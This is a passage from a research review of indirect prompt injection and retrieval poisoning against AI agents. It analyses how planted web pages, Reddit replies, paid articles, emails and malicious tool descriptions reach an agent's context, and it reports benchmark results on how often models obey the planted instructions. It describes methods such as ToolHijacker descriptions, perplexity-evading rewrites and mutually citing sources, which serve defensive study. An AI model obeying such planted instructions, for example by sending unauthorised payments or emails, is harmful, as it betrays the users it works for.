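| GRADA | 5% | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| GMTP | 6% | 14.6 | 0.30 |
| RAGuard | 36% | 118.2 | 0.43 |
| ProGRank | 0% | 4.7 | 0.30 |

ProGRank stopped every attack by this measure, but it took nearly five seconds per search, which is a long wait when an agent may search many times during one task. Its answer quality was lower than the undefended system's on HotpotQA, slightly lower on one of the other two datasets, and slightly higher on the other. GRADA was almost as effective and took under a second, but it lowered answer quality on HotpotQA more than ProGRank did.

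Each query in these tests had only 50 clean passages to search, far fewer than in a real corpus. All three attacks also used optimised tokens, which produce the fragile matches that ProGRank penalises, so the results are weak evidence about planted text in ordinary language.

### Attackers who adapt

Yin, Qi and Cheng also tested attackers who tried to evade ProGRank, and these attackers still succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. Other defences have done worse. Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing, perplexity filters and masking were all insufficient against an attacker who took them into account. Nie and colleagues ran their new attack against four published defences, and it still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time.

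An attacker can adapt to a perplexity filter by writing normally. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so jumbled words tend to score high. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, unmodified documents averaged 143, while some optimised documents scored in the thousands. But documents with a copied query averaged 100 or 119, depending on the dataset, and those that a language model had rewritten to match the query averaged 53 or 74. A filter that removed high scores would drop genuine documents before these.

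Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of RAGPart and RAGMask. A document stating that the capital of France is Berlin naturally matches a question about France's capital. The match doesn't depend on any small group of tokens, and similarity scores don't measure whether a statement is true.

An email about the warehouse lease from the landlord's compromised account would be hard to stop for the same reasons. Hiding a few words would barely change the email's similarity to the office manager's question. A filter could still recognise the instructions to her assistant, unless the attacker phrased them as a question a landlord might ask.

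## Whether planted pages reach an agent through web search

In the tests so far, researchers planted text directly in a collection that the system was certain to search. An attacker on the open web can publish a page within minutes, but an agent will find it only if a search engine has collected the page, added it to its index and ranked it near the top for the agent's query. The attacker controls none of these steps and has no private copy of the search engine to test pages on.

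### Getting indexed and ranked

Search engines collect pages with crawlers, programs that find new pages mainly by following links and can miss a page that nothing links to. For this reason, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) supplemented a public web archive with two services that scan internet addresses directly.

A new page or comment also takes time to appear in search results, and the engine may later demote or drop it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) mention both limits in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* but did not measure the delay. The delay can be short. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *GEOHUNTER* that a Chinese television programme showed in March 2026 how a paid service got major AI assistants to recommend a made-up product within days.

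Some published text goes unread, even when it is meant for AI systems. Website owners can publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises their site for such systems. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, cite traffic records for about 38,000 domains with this file, 97% of which had no recorded requests for it in May 2026.

In the corpus experiments, a passage's rank depended on its own text. Web search engines also use signals from outside the page, such as links from other sites. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) also lists clicks and other user behaviour as signals, which attackers might try to fake. Search engines forbid some methods of raising a page's rank, including stuffing it with keywords and building link farms (networks of sites that exist to link to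 each other). *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that outsiders don't know which retrieval methods AI search products use.

Chang and colleagues' attacker could test every change to a prefix immediately by calling the embedding model. An attacker on the web can see which pages rank for a query, but has to publish each change and wait for the crawler to return before seeing its effect. They should therefore get far fewer attempts, though this is inferred from how crawling works, not measured.

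### Listed, read as a snippet, or opened in full

How much of a page's text reaches the model depends on the search system and on whether the agent opens the page. If the system passes on only a list of titles and addresses, the model receives none of the page's body text. Many systems add a snippet, an extract of about 25 words. If the agent opens the page, the model may receive all of it, or as much as the system's length limit allows.

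Instructions that an attacker puts in a page's title reach the model as soon as the page appears in the search results. Instructions far down the page reach it only if the search engine includes them in the snippet or the agent opens the page. The agent usually chooses which results to open, but some sites block it from opening their pages. Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so the three research systems that Zhang and colleagues tested normally receive only snippets of its threads.

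An agent that never searches won't encounter a planted page in any form. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested agents built with the OpenClaw software. Without an explicit instruction to search, the agent searched in 29% of cases with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and in 0.3% with MiniMax-M2.7. With the instruction, it searched in at least 99% of cases. A low attack success rate without the instruction would therefore be weak evidence that the models resist planted text.

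### Manipulated pages in AI search engines

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed manipulated pages through nine AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Black-hat search engine optimisation (SEO) means raising a page's rank by forbidden methods.

The researchers ran 11,800 search terms through Google and saved the top 50 results for each. In these results, they found pages that used any of five black-hat methods and kept 200 examples of each method, pairing each page with the search term that had returned it. They then gave the search term from each example to each AI system three times, for 27,000 requests in total.

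| Stage | The attack counts as stopped if | Share stopped, of attacks entering the stage | Left from every 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the query | The system decides not to search | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | The page is not among the results | 98.2% | 15 |
| Summarising | The answer does not cite the page | 85.2% | 2 |

The last column is the product of the stage rates, and it matches the overall blocking rate of 99.78% that Chen and colleagues report. They measured success by citations because a black-hat optimiser wants people to click a link. For an indirect prompt injection to work, the model only has to read it, so the 13 pages that the systems retrieved but didn't cite could still have exposed the model to instructions. The exposure rate is therefore closer to 1.5% than to 0.2%.

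The retrieval stage stopped most of the attacks, but much of this may have been unrelated to detecting manipulation. The black-hat pages could have come from anywhere in Google's top 50, and AI systems often retrieve far fewer results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, three systems averaged between 6 and 28 pages per question. An honest page in 40th place would often have been missed too. To separate the effect of detection from that of search rank, researchers would need to compare the black-hat pages with ordinary pages from the same positions.

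The first stage also provides little evidence about everyday questions, because 600 of the 1,000 pairs used search terms connected with illegal or prohibited content. A system may decline to look up such terms regardless of which pages exist. ChatGPT declined to search in 75.8% of cases, compared with 16.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Perplexity.

Chen and colleagues' keyword-stuffed pages had no success against any system. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of plain keyword search, by contrast, pages that repeated the query's main terms always reached the top ten. One difference is that Chen and colleagues' pages used popular search terms unrelated to their content. The method that got furthest, semantic confusion, surrounds an illicit promotion with legitimate text copied from elsewhere.

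All 1,000 examples came from attacks on an ordinary search engine. Chen and colleagues also set up 450 websites to test seven methods aimed at AI search. Two of these doubled the manipulation rate compared with a baseline. One fills a page with the rewritten queries the system is likely to generate, and the other divides the text into segments. This shows that attackers can adapt, though the resulting rate may still be low.

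### Adding text to a page that already ranks

An attacker can avoid most of the difficulty of getting a page to rank well in search results by adding text to somebody else's page. For example, a popular Reddit thread about cancelling an internet contract may already rank near the top for that question. Anyone with an account can reply to the thread, and the reply becomes part of the same page, so the attacker benefits from the site's existing reputation.

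Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. They used three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and dating apps. An attacker can't predict all the searches that such an agent will run. But different searches on a topic often return the same pages, and the researchers measured this as

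**recurrence of a page = questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved it / all questions on the topic**

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison, giving the video a recurrence of 1. With each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a page with user-written content that the system retrieved for two or more questions.

The researchers carried out the attack by intercepting search results on their way to the agent, without changing the live web. If the results included a chosen page, their software inserted about 13 words into its snippet to recommend an invented product or business. Otherwise it added nothing, so the attack still depended on Google's real ranking. The table shows how often the search returned an altered page and how often the report then named the invented product or business.

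| System | What the attacker altered | Altered page returned | Named in the report, all runs | Named, if the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | One page | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| | Three pages | 88% | 46% | 52% |
| | A whole Reddit community | 90% | 51% | 57% |
| Co-STORM | One page | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| | Three pages | 66% | 41% | 62% |
| | A whole Reddit community | 67% | 41% | 61% |
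| OmniThink | One page | 57% | 22% | 38% |
| | Three pages | 79% | 33% | 42% |
| | A whole Reddit community | 86% | 20% | 23% |

Reports named the invented product or business in 22% to 37% of all runs, and in 38% to 51% of runs where the search returned the altered page. The paper's summary incorrectly describes the second range as the share of cases in which reports cited the attacker's text.

These return rates are far higher than any in Chen and colleagues' study, and they come from real search results. However, they measure how often the host page was returned, not how often a new comment on it would have reached the agent. The software added the attacker's text after the search engine had produced the snippet. In a real search, the snippet would contain about 25 words from the page, which might not include the attacker's text. Moderators might also delete the comment before the engine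 indexes it, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how often this would happen.

The researchers also chose their target pages from each system's own search logs, while an outsider would have to run likely searches and guess which pages recur. Any two of the three systems shared only 13% to 20% of their recurring pages.

In a further test, the agents received full Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words of planted text to the end of three pages per topic. The searches returned an altered page in 36% of runs with Co-STORM, 62% with OmniThink and 76% with STORM. The agent's report named the invented product or business in 19%, 18% and 31% of all runs, respectively. Even when a search returns an altered page, the planted text may not reach the model, because Co-STORM cuts the combined text to 1,000 words per turn and OmniThink passes on only the three most similar chunks for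 each section of its report.

The planted text in all these tests made a recommendation rather than giving the agent an instruction. The rates at which reports repeated it are therefore poor evidence of whether a model would obey an instruction in the same place. This doesn't affect the return rates, because the added text had no influence on the search.

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial products without posting false content publicly, so they looked at which pages those products cite. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may be much less exposed, or it may read such pages without citing them.

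Blocking eight sites that host user content would stop this attack on those sites. In Co-STORM, the block reduced the average number of retrieved pages from 12.5 to 10.2 and a quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score may not reflect the value of first-hand experience, which people often look for on such sites.

### Paid articles

Companies already pay for placement on sites that AI assistants read. Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a seller of such services and noted which accounts published them. They found more accounts doing the same work by searching for the names of other clients that these accounts promoted. In total, they identified 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these and judged 466,357 of their articles to be paid promotion.

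In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants for buying advice in nine product and service categories and examined the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of them. The share rises to 7.2% with likely copies on other sites, and to 20% with every page that names the client in question. The 20% figure includes genuine coverage, so it is an upper limit. The researchers modelled their questions on the titles of the network's articles, so ordinary shoppers' questions would probably lead to the network less often.

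Accounts in the network wrote 18% of the pages that Baidu's assistant Wenxin cited, but none of those that ChatGPT cited. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns.

Of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the clients in the test, 13 (21%) were cited by at least one assistant, compared with 4 of 391 (1%) on the video platform Bilibili. The Baijiahao accounts probably benefited from the platform's place in Baidu's search. They also had far larger audiences, typically thousands of followers compared with nine on Bilibili, so the platform may not fully explain the difference.

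Publishing more articles did not make success more likely. In a separate test with 14 clients, the number of articles about a client over the previous year was not clearly related to how often assistants named it. Assistants named the client in 59% of answers when a cited page mentioned it and in 15% when none did. This difference does not show that the pages caused the mentions, because a well-known brand would appear more often in both pages and answers.

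The network's articles are advertisements, and Tang and colleagues don't report finding hidden instructions for AI systems in them. But the articles do show that outsiders can get text they chose into the pages that assistants use. The same accounts could in principle publish such instructions, though platforms might remove those more readily than product rankings.

### Planted instructions on public pages

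Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about injections. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from the two address-scanning services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The true number is higher, since the search would have missed unfamiliar wording and most languages other than English.

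None of this shows that an agent read the instructions. A crawler archives pages whether or not anyone searches for them, but an agent sees only the few pages that a search engine ranks highly for its query. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth in popularity. This suggests that typical injected pages rank poorly in search results, but domain popularity is an indirect measure, because a page on an obscure site can still come first for a narrow question.

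Most of the instructions also had little to do with attacking an agent's user. Site operators had written 80.6% of those in the crawl, often to disrupt or identify automated visitors. Only 1.8% were in comments or other user posts, so attackers rarely placed overt instructions on sites they didn't run, at least in wording the search could detect. Of all 15,387 injections, 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden prompts.

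About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends along with a page. Search snippets would not normally include these headers, and an agent that opened the page would probably miss them too if its software passed on only the visible text.

To test whether models would comply, the researchers gave 100 of the pages directly to 13 models and asked for summaries, presenting each page in four formats for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instructions in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot from a browser, and 0.2% with the complete server response. Many inputs in the last format were too long for the models, and about a quarter of those runs ended in errors. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test complete agents. They measured how often models comply when the planted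 text is certain to be in their input. Other studies do the same. For example, *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) edits a page that the system has already retrieved.

Injections can stay online for a long time. The team found archived copies from a year earlier for 89% of the pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection. Search engines therefore had time to index the text, but estimating agents' exposure to it would require logs of what they searched for and opened.

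### Rare and popular questions

These studies did not directly vary how much competition a new web page faces, so the effect of competition mostly has to be inferred. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, queries with strong clean passages were harder to attack, and roughly the same should hold on the web.

Suppose the office manager asks her assistant to search for an error code on the warehouse's old heating unit, and only two forum posts mention the code. An attacker's page about it would have little competition, possibly none from reputable sites. If she asks for the best accounting software instead, the attacker has to outrank thousands of pages, many from established publishers that other sites have linked to for years.

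Black-hat optimisers already target unusual search phrases for this reason. Chen and colleagues argue that AI search weakens the method because it rewrites queries into standard wording. Rewriting helps when a common question is worded unusually, but it can't help much when the subject itself is rare, because rewording a query doesn't create good pages about the error code.

Adding text to existing pages works best on subjects that many people discuss in public, unlike planting a new page, which has its best chance on subjects that hardly anyone has written about. Zhang and colleagues found 48 user-written pages that recurred in STORM's searches on cancelling a Comcast contract, but only one on weight-loss supplements. In the main tests, the searches almost never returned the altered pages for the two supplement topics. In a later test with 460 more varied supplement questions, they returned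 an altered page for 21.5% of the questions.

Popular questions can still be more useful to an attacker who doesn't care which user they reach, because even a low retrieval rate produces many retrievals over enough searches, as it did for the broad email about personnel subjects. This doesn't help an attacker trying to reach only the office manager.

Tang and colleagues' results show that it is hard to predict which subjects are open to manipulation. In five of the 14 categories, including exam preparation, assistants named the network's client in at least 79% of answers, while in four others, including cat food, they did so in at most 17%. Neither the number of paid articles nor the presence of a dominant brand explained the difference. The supply of good independent pages might explain it, but the researchers do not report testing that.

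## Which messages, pages and files the agent opens

An agent chooses among emails, files and tools much as it chooses which web results to open. If an office manager asks her AI assistant for a date in the lease, it might list five emails, open the signed lease and answer from it. If one of those emails was planted, the assistant would have seen only its subject line.

Agents also take different routes through the same task. *MobileProbe* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, points out that an agent never sees the planted text if its route bypasses it. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), which tests agents that operate a computer, has a separate category, "Navigation Fail", for runs in which the agent never reached the location of the planted text.

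### Content the task requires

Wang and colleagues' distinction between participants and bystanders suggests that an agent is most likely to see planted text when it can't do its task without reading that text.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes a set of tests in which the agent has to read the content that contains the injection to finish the user's task. The injection presents the harmful action as a required first step.

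In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed it. The 0% attack success rate is therefore mostly due to the model not following the text, rather than not reaching it.

Whether a task requires a particular record can also depend on the agent. One agent may check a second source that another considers unnecessary.

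### Text planted later in a task

Rashidi's tests of GPT-4o-mini show that exposure to planted text can fall quickly when the agent has no need to continue. Each of the 20 tasks had a sequence of three tools, and Rashidi planted the text in the output of one tool at a time. The table adds the later positions to the two reported earlier.

| Position of the planted text | Runs that reached it | Successful attacks | ASR, all runs | Compliance, exposed runs |
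|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 | 60% | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Second tool | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4 | 20% | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Third tool | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 | 10% | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Fourth call | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth call | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

In one task, the user asked which meetings were scheduled that week. The agent answered after checking the calendar, so it never reached the contact lookup, which was second in the sequence and contained the planted text. Giving the agent seven turns instead of five made almost no difference to the attack's success, because the agent usually stopped once it had an answer.

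The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weak evidence that the agent resists planted text. No task needed more than three tools, so the agent could reach those positions only by making extra calls, which it did in five runs. A longer task might well have exposed it to planted text at the fourth or fifth position.

The file tasks show that position alone doesn't determine exposure. The attack succeeded in three of the four tasks when the planted text was in the second tool's output, and in two when it was in the first tool's output. The agent usually searched for a file first, then had to open it to summarise it or use its contents.

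Rashidi suggests checking at least the first tool's output for planted instructions, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks happened there. But that share comes from a test that tried every position equally often. An attacker who expects the agent to summarise a report would put the text in the report, and a check limited to the first tool would miss it.

If compliance at the second position had stayed at 67%, the lower exposure alone would have cut the attack success rate to 23%, close to the 20% that Rashidi measured. Exposure didn't change between the second and third positions, but the success rate fell because compliance did, with two attacks succeeding instead of four.

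An appendix to the paper gives compliance at the third position as 0%, but the counts are two successes in seven exposed runs, or 29%, which matches the paper's main discussion. Rashidi suggests that the harmless results an agent has already read may make a late instruction less persuasive, but also lists other explanations. The sample is too small to show that compliance fell at later positions. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts, are roughly 44% to 84% for the first position, 25% to 84% for the second and 8% to 64% for the third.

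The exposure counts are inferred from the number of tool calls, so they can be wrong when an agent uses the tools out of order. A software fault also kept the planted text from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and position. The affected tools came second or third in their tasks, so the fault may account for up to five of the 26 runs without exposure at those positions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted text, but it used tools much less. It made no tool calls in 54 of its 120 runs and only one call in each of another 48, so text in a second tool's output had little chance of reaching it. When the text was in the first tool's output, Haiku called no tool in 9 of 20 runs and did not follow the text in the other 11. Those 11 runs are still compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 24%.

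In all four deletion tasks at that position, Haiku made no tool calls, so it avoided the planted text but also didn't carry out the user's request.

### Exposure across sixteen models

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured exposure on a much larger scale. They gave 16 models 618 tasks, such as changing a password or paying back friends, in AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine apps for things like email, text messages, payments and shopping.

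Each task in the main condition contained several planted problems. One was an injection, text containing a request for whoever read it to do something outside the task. For example, a note on a payment might include a request to send a small extra payment to a stranger. The software recorded whether the injection appeared in anything the agent received, which is more direct than counting tool calls.

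The injected text reached the agent in 53.4% of 33,814 runs. The agent took the requested action in 20.4% of the runs in which it received the text and in 0.2% of the others. The overall rate is therefore

**0.534 × 0.204 + 0.466 × 0.002 = 0.109 + 0.001 = 0.110**

or about 11%. In numbers of runs, the text reached the agent about 18,060 times and the agent acted on it about 3,680 times. In roughly 30 more runs, the agent took a matching action without having received the text. Exposure multiplied by compliance leaves those out, but they add only 0.1 percentage points.

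Lia and Dipta counted an attempt as following the injection even if the app refused it or the agent later reversed it, so an attacker who needed the payment to go through would have succeeded less than 11% of the time.

The exposure rate is also higher than it would be in many ordinary tasks. Lia and Dipta built the tasks from 206 scenarios, and in 195 of them they added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages. They also put the injection in a record they expected the agent to need. The injection still failed to reach the agent in almost half the runs.

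The location of the text may explain part of this. A second kind of planted text, a request from one of the user's contacts to change the task, reached the agent in 74.2% of runs. About 97% of these requests were in texts or emails, which the added sentence told the agent to read, compared with only 66% of the injections. Most of the other injections were in product listings and payment notes. Lia and Dipta don't report exposure by app, so this explanation is untested.

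The models differed in both exposure and compliance. The table shows ten of the 16.

| Model | Tasks solved with nothing planted | Exposure rate | Followed the injection, all runs | Followed it, exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 64% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 70% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92% | 75% | 14% | 19% |
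| GPT-6 Astra | 91% | 69% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 59% | 8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 63% | 19% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59% | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 40% | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 40% | 42% | 7% | 16% |

More capable agents encountered the planted text more often. Across all 16 models, the correlation between exposure to that text and the share of tasks solved with nothing planted was 0.95. An agent that looks through more records probably solves more tasks and also reads more of what other people wrote in them.

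As a result, a weak agent can look safer than it is. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B followed the injection in 7% of all runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%, but they followed it at almost the same rate in runs where the text reached them. Qwen3 235B had a slightly lower overall rate than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although it followed the injection much more often when exposed. If Qwen3 235B had encountered the text as often as Gemini did, and its rate when exposed had stayed the same, its overall rate would have been about 23%.

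Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also had high exposure to the planted text but rarely acted on it. Fable's zero is rounded, as it followed the injection in 0.3% of all runs, or about two. Fable, Astra and Gemini attempted each task once, while the other models in the table attempted each task four times.

Averaged over the 16 models, agents followed requests from the user's contacts in 46.2% of exposed runs, compared with 19.5% for injections. Fable followed these requests in 37%. The requests didn't cause all of the unauthorised changes, because agents made the same change in 7.1% of runs in which they never received the request. Lia and Dipta treat these requests as a separate problem from injection, but an attacker who had taken over the landlord's email account could send one to the office manager.

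Injections in text messages caused agents to fail 24.3% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed, compared with 3.6% for injections in emails. Without knowing how often agents saw the injections in each app, we can't tell whether they read the texts more often or trusted them more. The two groups also involved different tasks, which could explain some of the gap.

### Items that are listed but not opened

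*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) shows how often an agent passes over a document it has already found. The documents were ordinary research papers with no planted instructions. Li and Zhao gave an agent 540 questions, each describing one paper it had to identify. The agent could search 3.16 million paper records and then look for evidence inside any paper it chose.

When the agent wrote its own keyword searches, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions (88%). The agent tried to look inside that paper on only 191 questions (35%). Li and Zhao call an appearance in the results "exposure", but an instruction in the body of a paper would not yet be in the context at that point.

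The agent opened papers near the top more often, but it also skipped many of those.

| Rank when the right paper first appeared | Questions | Agent later looked inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 175 | 92 (53%) |
| 6–20 | 161 | 60 (37%) |
| 21–50 | 79 | 26 (33%) |
| 51–200 | 61 | 13 (21%) |

Even among the 175 papers ranked in the top five, the agent never opened 83. The results don't prove that a higher rank makes an agent more likely to open a paper, since papers near the top may have had more promising titles.

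The agent usually had opportunities to go back to the right paper, since it typically took another 13 actions after the paper first appeared. But many runs ended at a limit on length or turns, including 167 of the 277 in which the agent listed the right paper, never opened it and answered incorrectly.

Li and Zhao then required the agent to open at least one unread paper after each search, if any remained, before searching again or answering. The agent opened papers 27% more often, but it opened the right one for only 199 questions, up from 191. The rule forced it to open a paper 1,720 times, and only 22 of those were the right paper. Opening more documents may therefore do little to raise the chance that an agent opens a particular one.

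Opening a paper didn't put all of it in the context either. The tool returned up to three extracts around words that matched the agent's query, each no longer than 1,800 characters. The agent would not have seen an instruction elsewhere in the paper, much as it would not see one in a chunk that an ordinary retrieval system didn't return.

These rates can't be applied directly to planted pages, because an attacker can write a title that seems to answer the user's question, while a real paper's title may not show that it is the right one. The 88% may also be too high for an ordinary search, because Li and Zhao made sure the searchable full texts included the papers the agent had to find. They ran each search method only once per question and with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

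### Descriptions of tools

An agent also chooses tools based on short descriptions that outsiders may have written. If there are too many tools to show the model at once, a retrieval system can compare the user's task with each description and send the k closest matches to the model, which reads them and picks a tool.

In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed ToolHijacker, an attack on both the retrieval and the selection of tools. The attacker adds one malicious tool with a two-part description. The first part explains what the tool does in terms close to the target task, so that the retrieval system returns it. The second part is meant to make the model choose that tool over the others.

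The attacker knew the kind of task, such as checking the weather, but not how users would phrase it. They also couldn't see the other tools, the value of k, the retrieval system or the model. They built their own version of the setup, with invented requests and tools, and used it to develop the description.

On MetaTool, one of the two test collections, the retrieval system returned the malicious tool every time, including when a language model wrote the matching part of the description in ordinary language. With a description the researchers developed using Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o chose the tool in 96.43% of cases. Tool descriptions may transfer between embedding models better than Chang and colleagues' optimised prefixes did, because they stay on the subject of the request.

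An email's body enters the context after the agent opens the email, but the model has to read a tool's description before deciding whether to use the tool. An instruction in the description could therefore affect the model even if it picks a different tool. If the model does pick the malicious tool, the attacker can also put text in the context through the tool's output.

These rates apply only once the malicious tool is installed, and *MalTool* (2026) notes that attackers first have to get users to install it. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the tool on an open platform and that it ends up in the agent's library. If one user in a thousand installed it (an invented figure), GPT-4o would choose it for about 0.1% of all users who asked for the target task.

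A user who has installed the tool, however, can be exposed repeatedly. Each time the user makes a matching request, the tool's description may be selected from among other tools' descriptions and added to the context. If the software shows the model all installed tools, the description is always included. Checking it before installation may not be enough, because Shi and colleagues cite research showing that a tool offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can change its description after the agent has approved it.

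## How benchmarks insert injected text and what their scores mean

Lia and Dipta could separate exposure from compliance because their software logged everything the agents received. Designers of injection benchmarks usually avoid having to separate the two by putting the planted text where the agent is almost certain to read it. The injection slot is the field or tool output that holds this text. How far a benchmark's score applies to attacks on a working system depends largely on how the designers chose the slot.

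### Slots on the agent's path

Each test in InjecAgent (2024) gives the model a user's request and a prepared tool response that already contains the attacker's instruction, and the model then decides what to do. The model doesn't search or choose a file or page, so by design it sees the planted text in every test. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures how often the model follows the instruction once it has seen it.

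AgentDojo, also from 2024, simulates an environment with banking, messaging, office and travel tools. Its records contain slots for injected text, and the attack fills those that a correct solution to the user's task would read. The agent still has to make the tool calls itself, so it can miss the text if it makes different calls or stops early.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used only AgentDojo runs in which Qwen3-8B had read the planted text, 521 in total. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) counts 629 test cases in AgentDojo. If Jia and colleagues ran each case once, the planted text reached the model in at least 83% of runs. The true share may be higher, because they kept only cases that they could complete both with and without the model's reasoning mode.

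WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, starts the agent on a page that contains the planted text. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) cites WASP's finding that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. Because the agents were already on the page, that figure does not measure how often an agent would have visited it.

In Hashmi and colleagues' own test, the attacker watches the agent work and decides when to add a notice to the next page the agent sees, so it doesn't have to choose a page in advance. A language model simulates the website, and it sometimes softens or leaves out a notice that no real page would show. During training, the researchers credited the attacker only if the notice appeared. Their test scores, however, cover every task that received a verdict, so the scores may include tasks in which the agent saw no notice.

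Abdelnabi and colleagues classify AgentDojo and WASP as end-to-end benchmarks, but not InjecAgent. Their definition requires retrieval from a data store only "where applicable", so a benchmark can count as end-to-end even if its designers made sure the agent would see the injected text.

Some benchmarks bypass the agent's tools. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that inserts the attacker's text at the beginning, middle or end of the context. Its tests include questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which the corpus-poisoning studies also used, but its planted text doesn't have to compete with other text to be retrieved. The platform's default attack inserts only the instruction part, and in Chang and colleagues' BEIR tests, the instruction part alone never reached the top five. However, PIArena's instructions are related to the surrounding text,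 so a search might return some of them.

A recent scheme for comparing benchmarks also omits exposure. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts injections by nine properties and applies the scheme to nine benchmarks. The properties include whether the user can see the text and whether it takes effect only under some condition, but not whether the system would retrieve it.

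Two of the nine properties do affect exposure. An injection about the subject of the user's request is more likely to match a search, and an attack split over several texts works only if the agent reads all of them. If each of two texts enters the context in 10% of runs (an invented figure), both enter in at most 10% of runs, and in 1% if the two events are independent.

### A guaranteed place in the search results

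*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* explicitly assumes "placement success", meaning that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for any search related to the user's task. The study then tests whether the agent recommends the product or service that these pages promote.

The researchers saved real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. When an agent ran its first search, their software returned the saved results for the main question, whatever the agent had typed. Planted pages replaced the first result or the first three of the ten, depending on the attack. Later searches on the same subject could also return planted pages, while unrelated searches went to the live search engine and returned results without planted pages.

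The overall attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives averages over 13 models.

| Attack | Places taken in the results | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | First | 0.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the page's code | First | 2.4% |
| A claim in the snippet that the page doesn't contain | First | 1.2% |
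| One page that imitates an official source | First | 14.2% |
| Three sources that appear to agree independently | First three | 24.8% |
| Three sources that cite one another | First three | 37.2% |

The attacks with the highest success rates also rely most on the assumption that planted pages are retrieved. For the last two attacks, an attacker would need three pages at the top of the results. If each page had a 10% chance of getting there, and the chances were independent, all three would get there in 0.1% of searches. (These figures are invented, and pages that link to one another might rise together.) The attack success rate increased with the number of different sources supporting the claim, but was insensitive to their rank.

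The genuine results may also have been weaker competition than usual, because the agent could read only the snippet for about 30% of them. Those sites had a paywall or blocked automated visits when the researchers collected the pages.

The first row is the closest to indirect prompt injection. Its average of 0.3% suggests that these models rarely followed hidden instructions when the page ranked first. This conclusion doesn't depend on how hard it is to rank first, because the researchers put the attacker's page there themselves.

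### A contest with a retrieval step

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a public contest in which participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorised email. Sometimes participants also had to get their emails retrieved. The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams.

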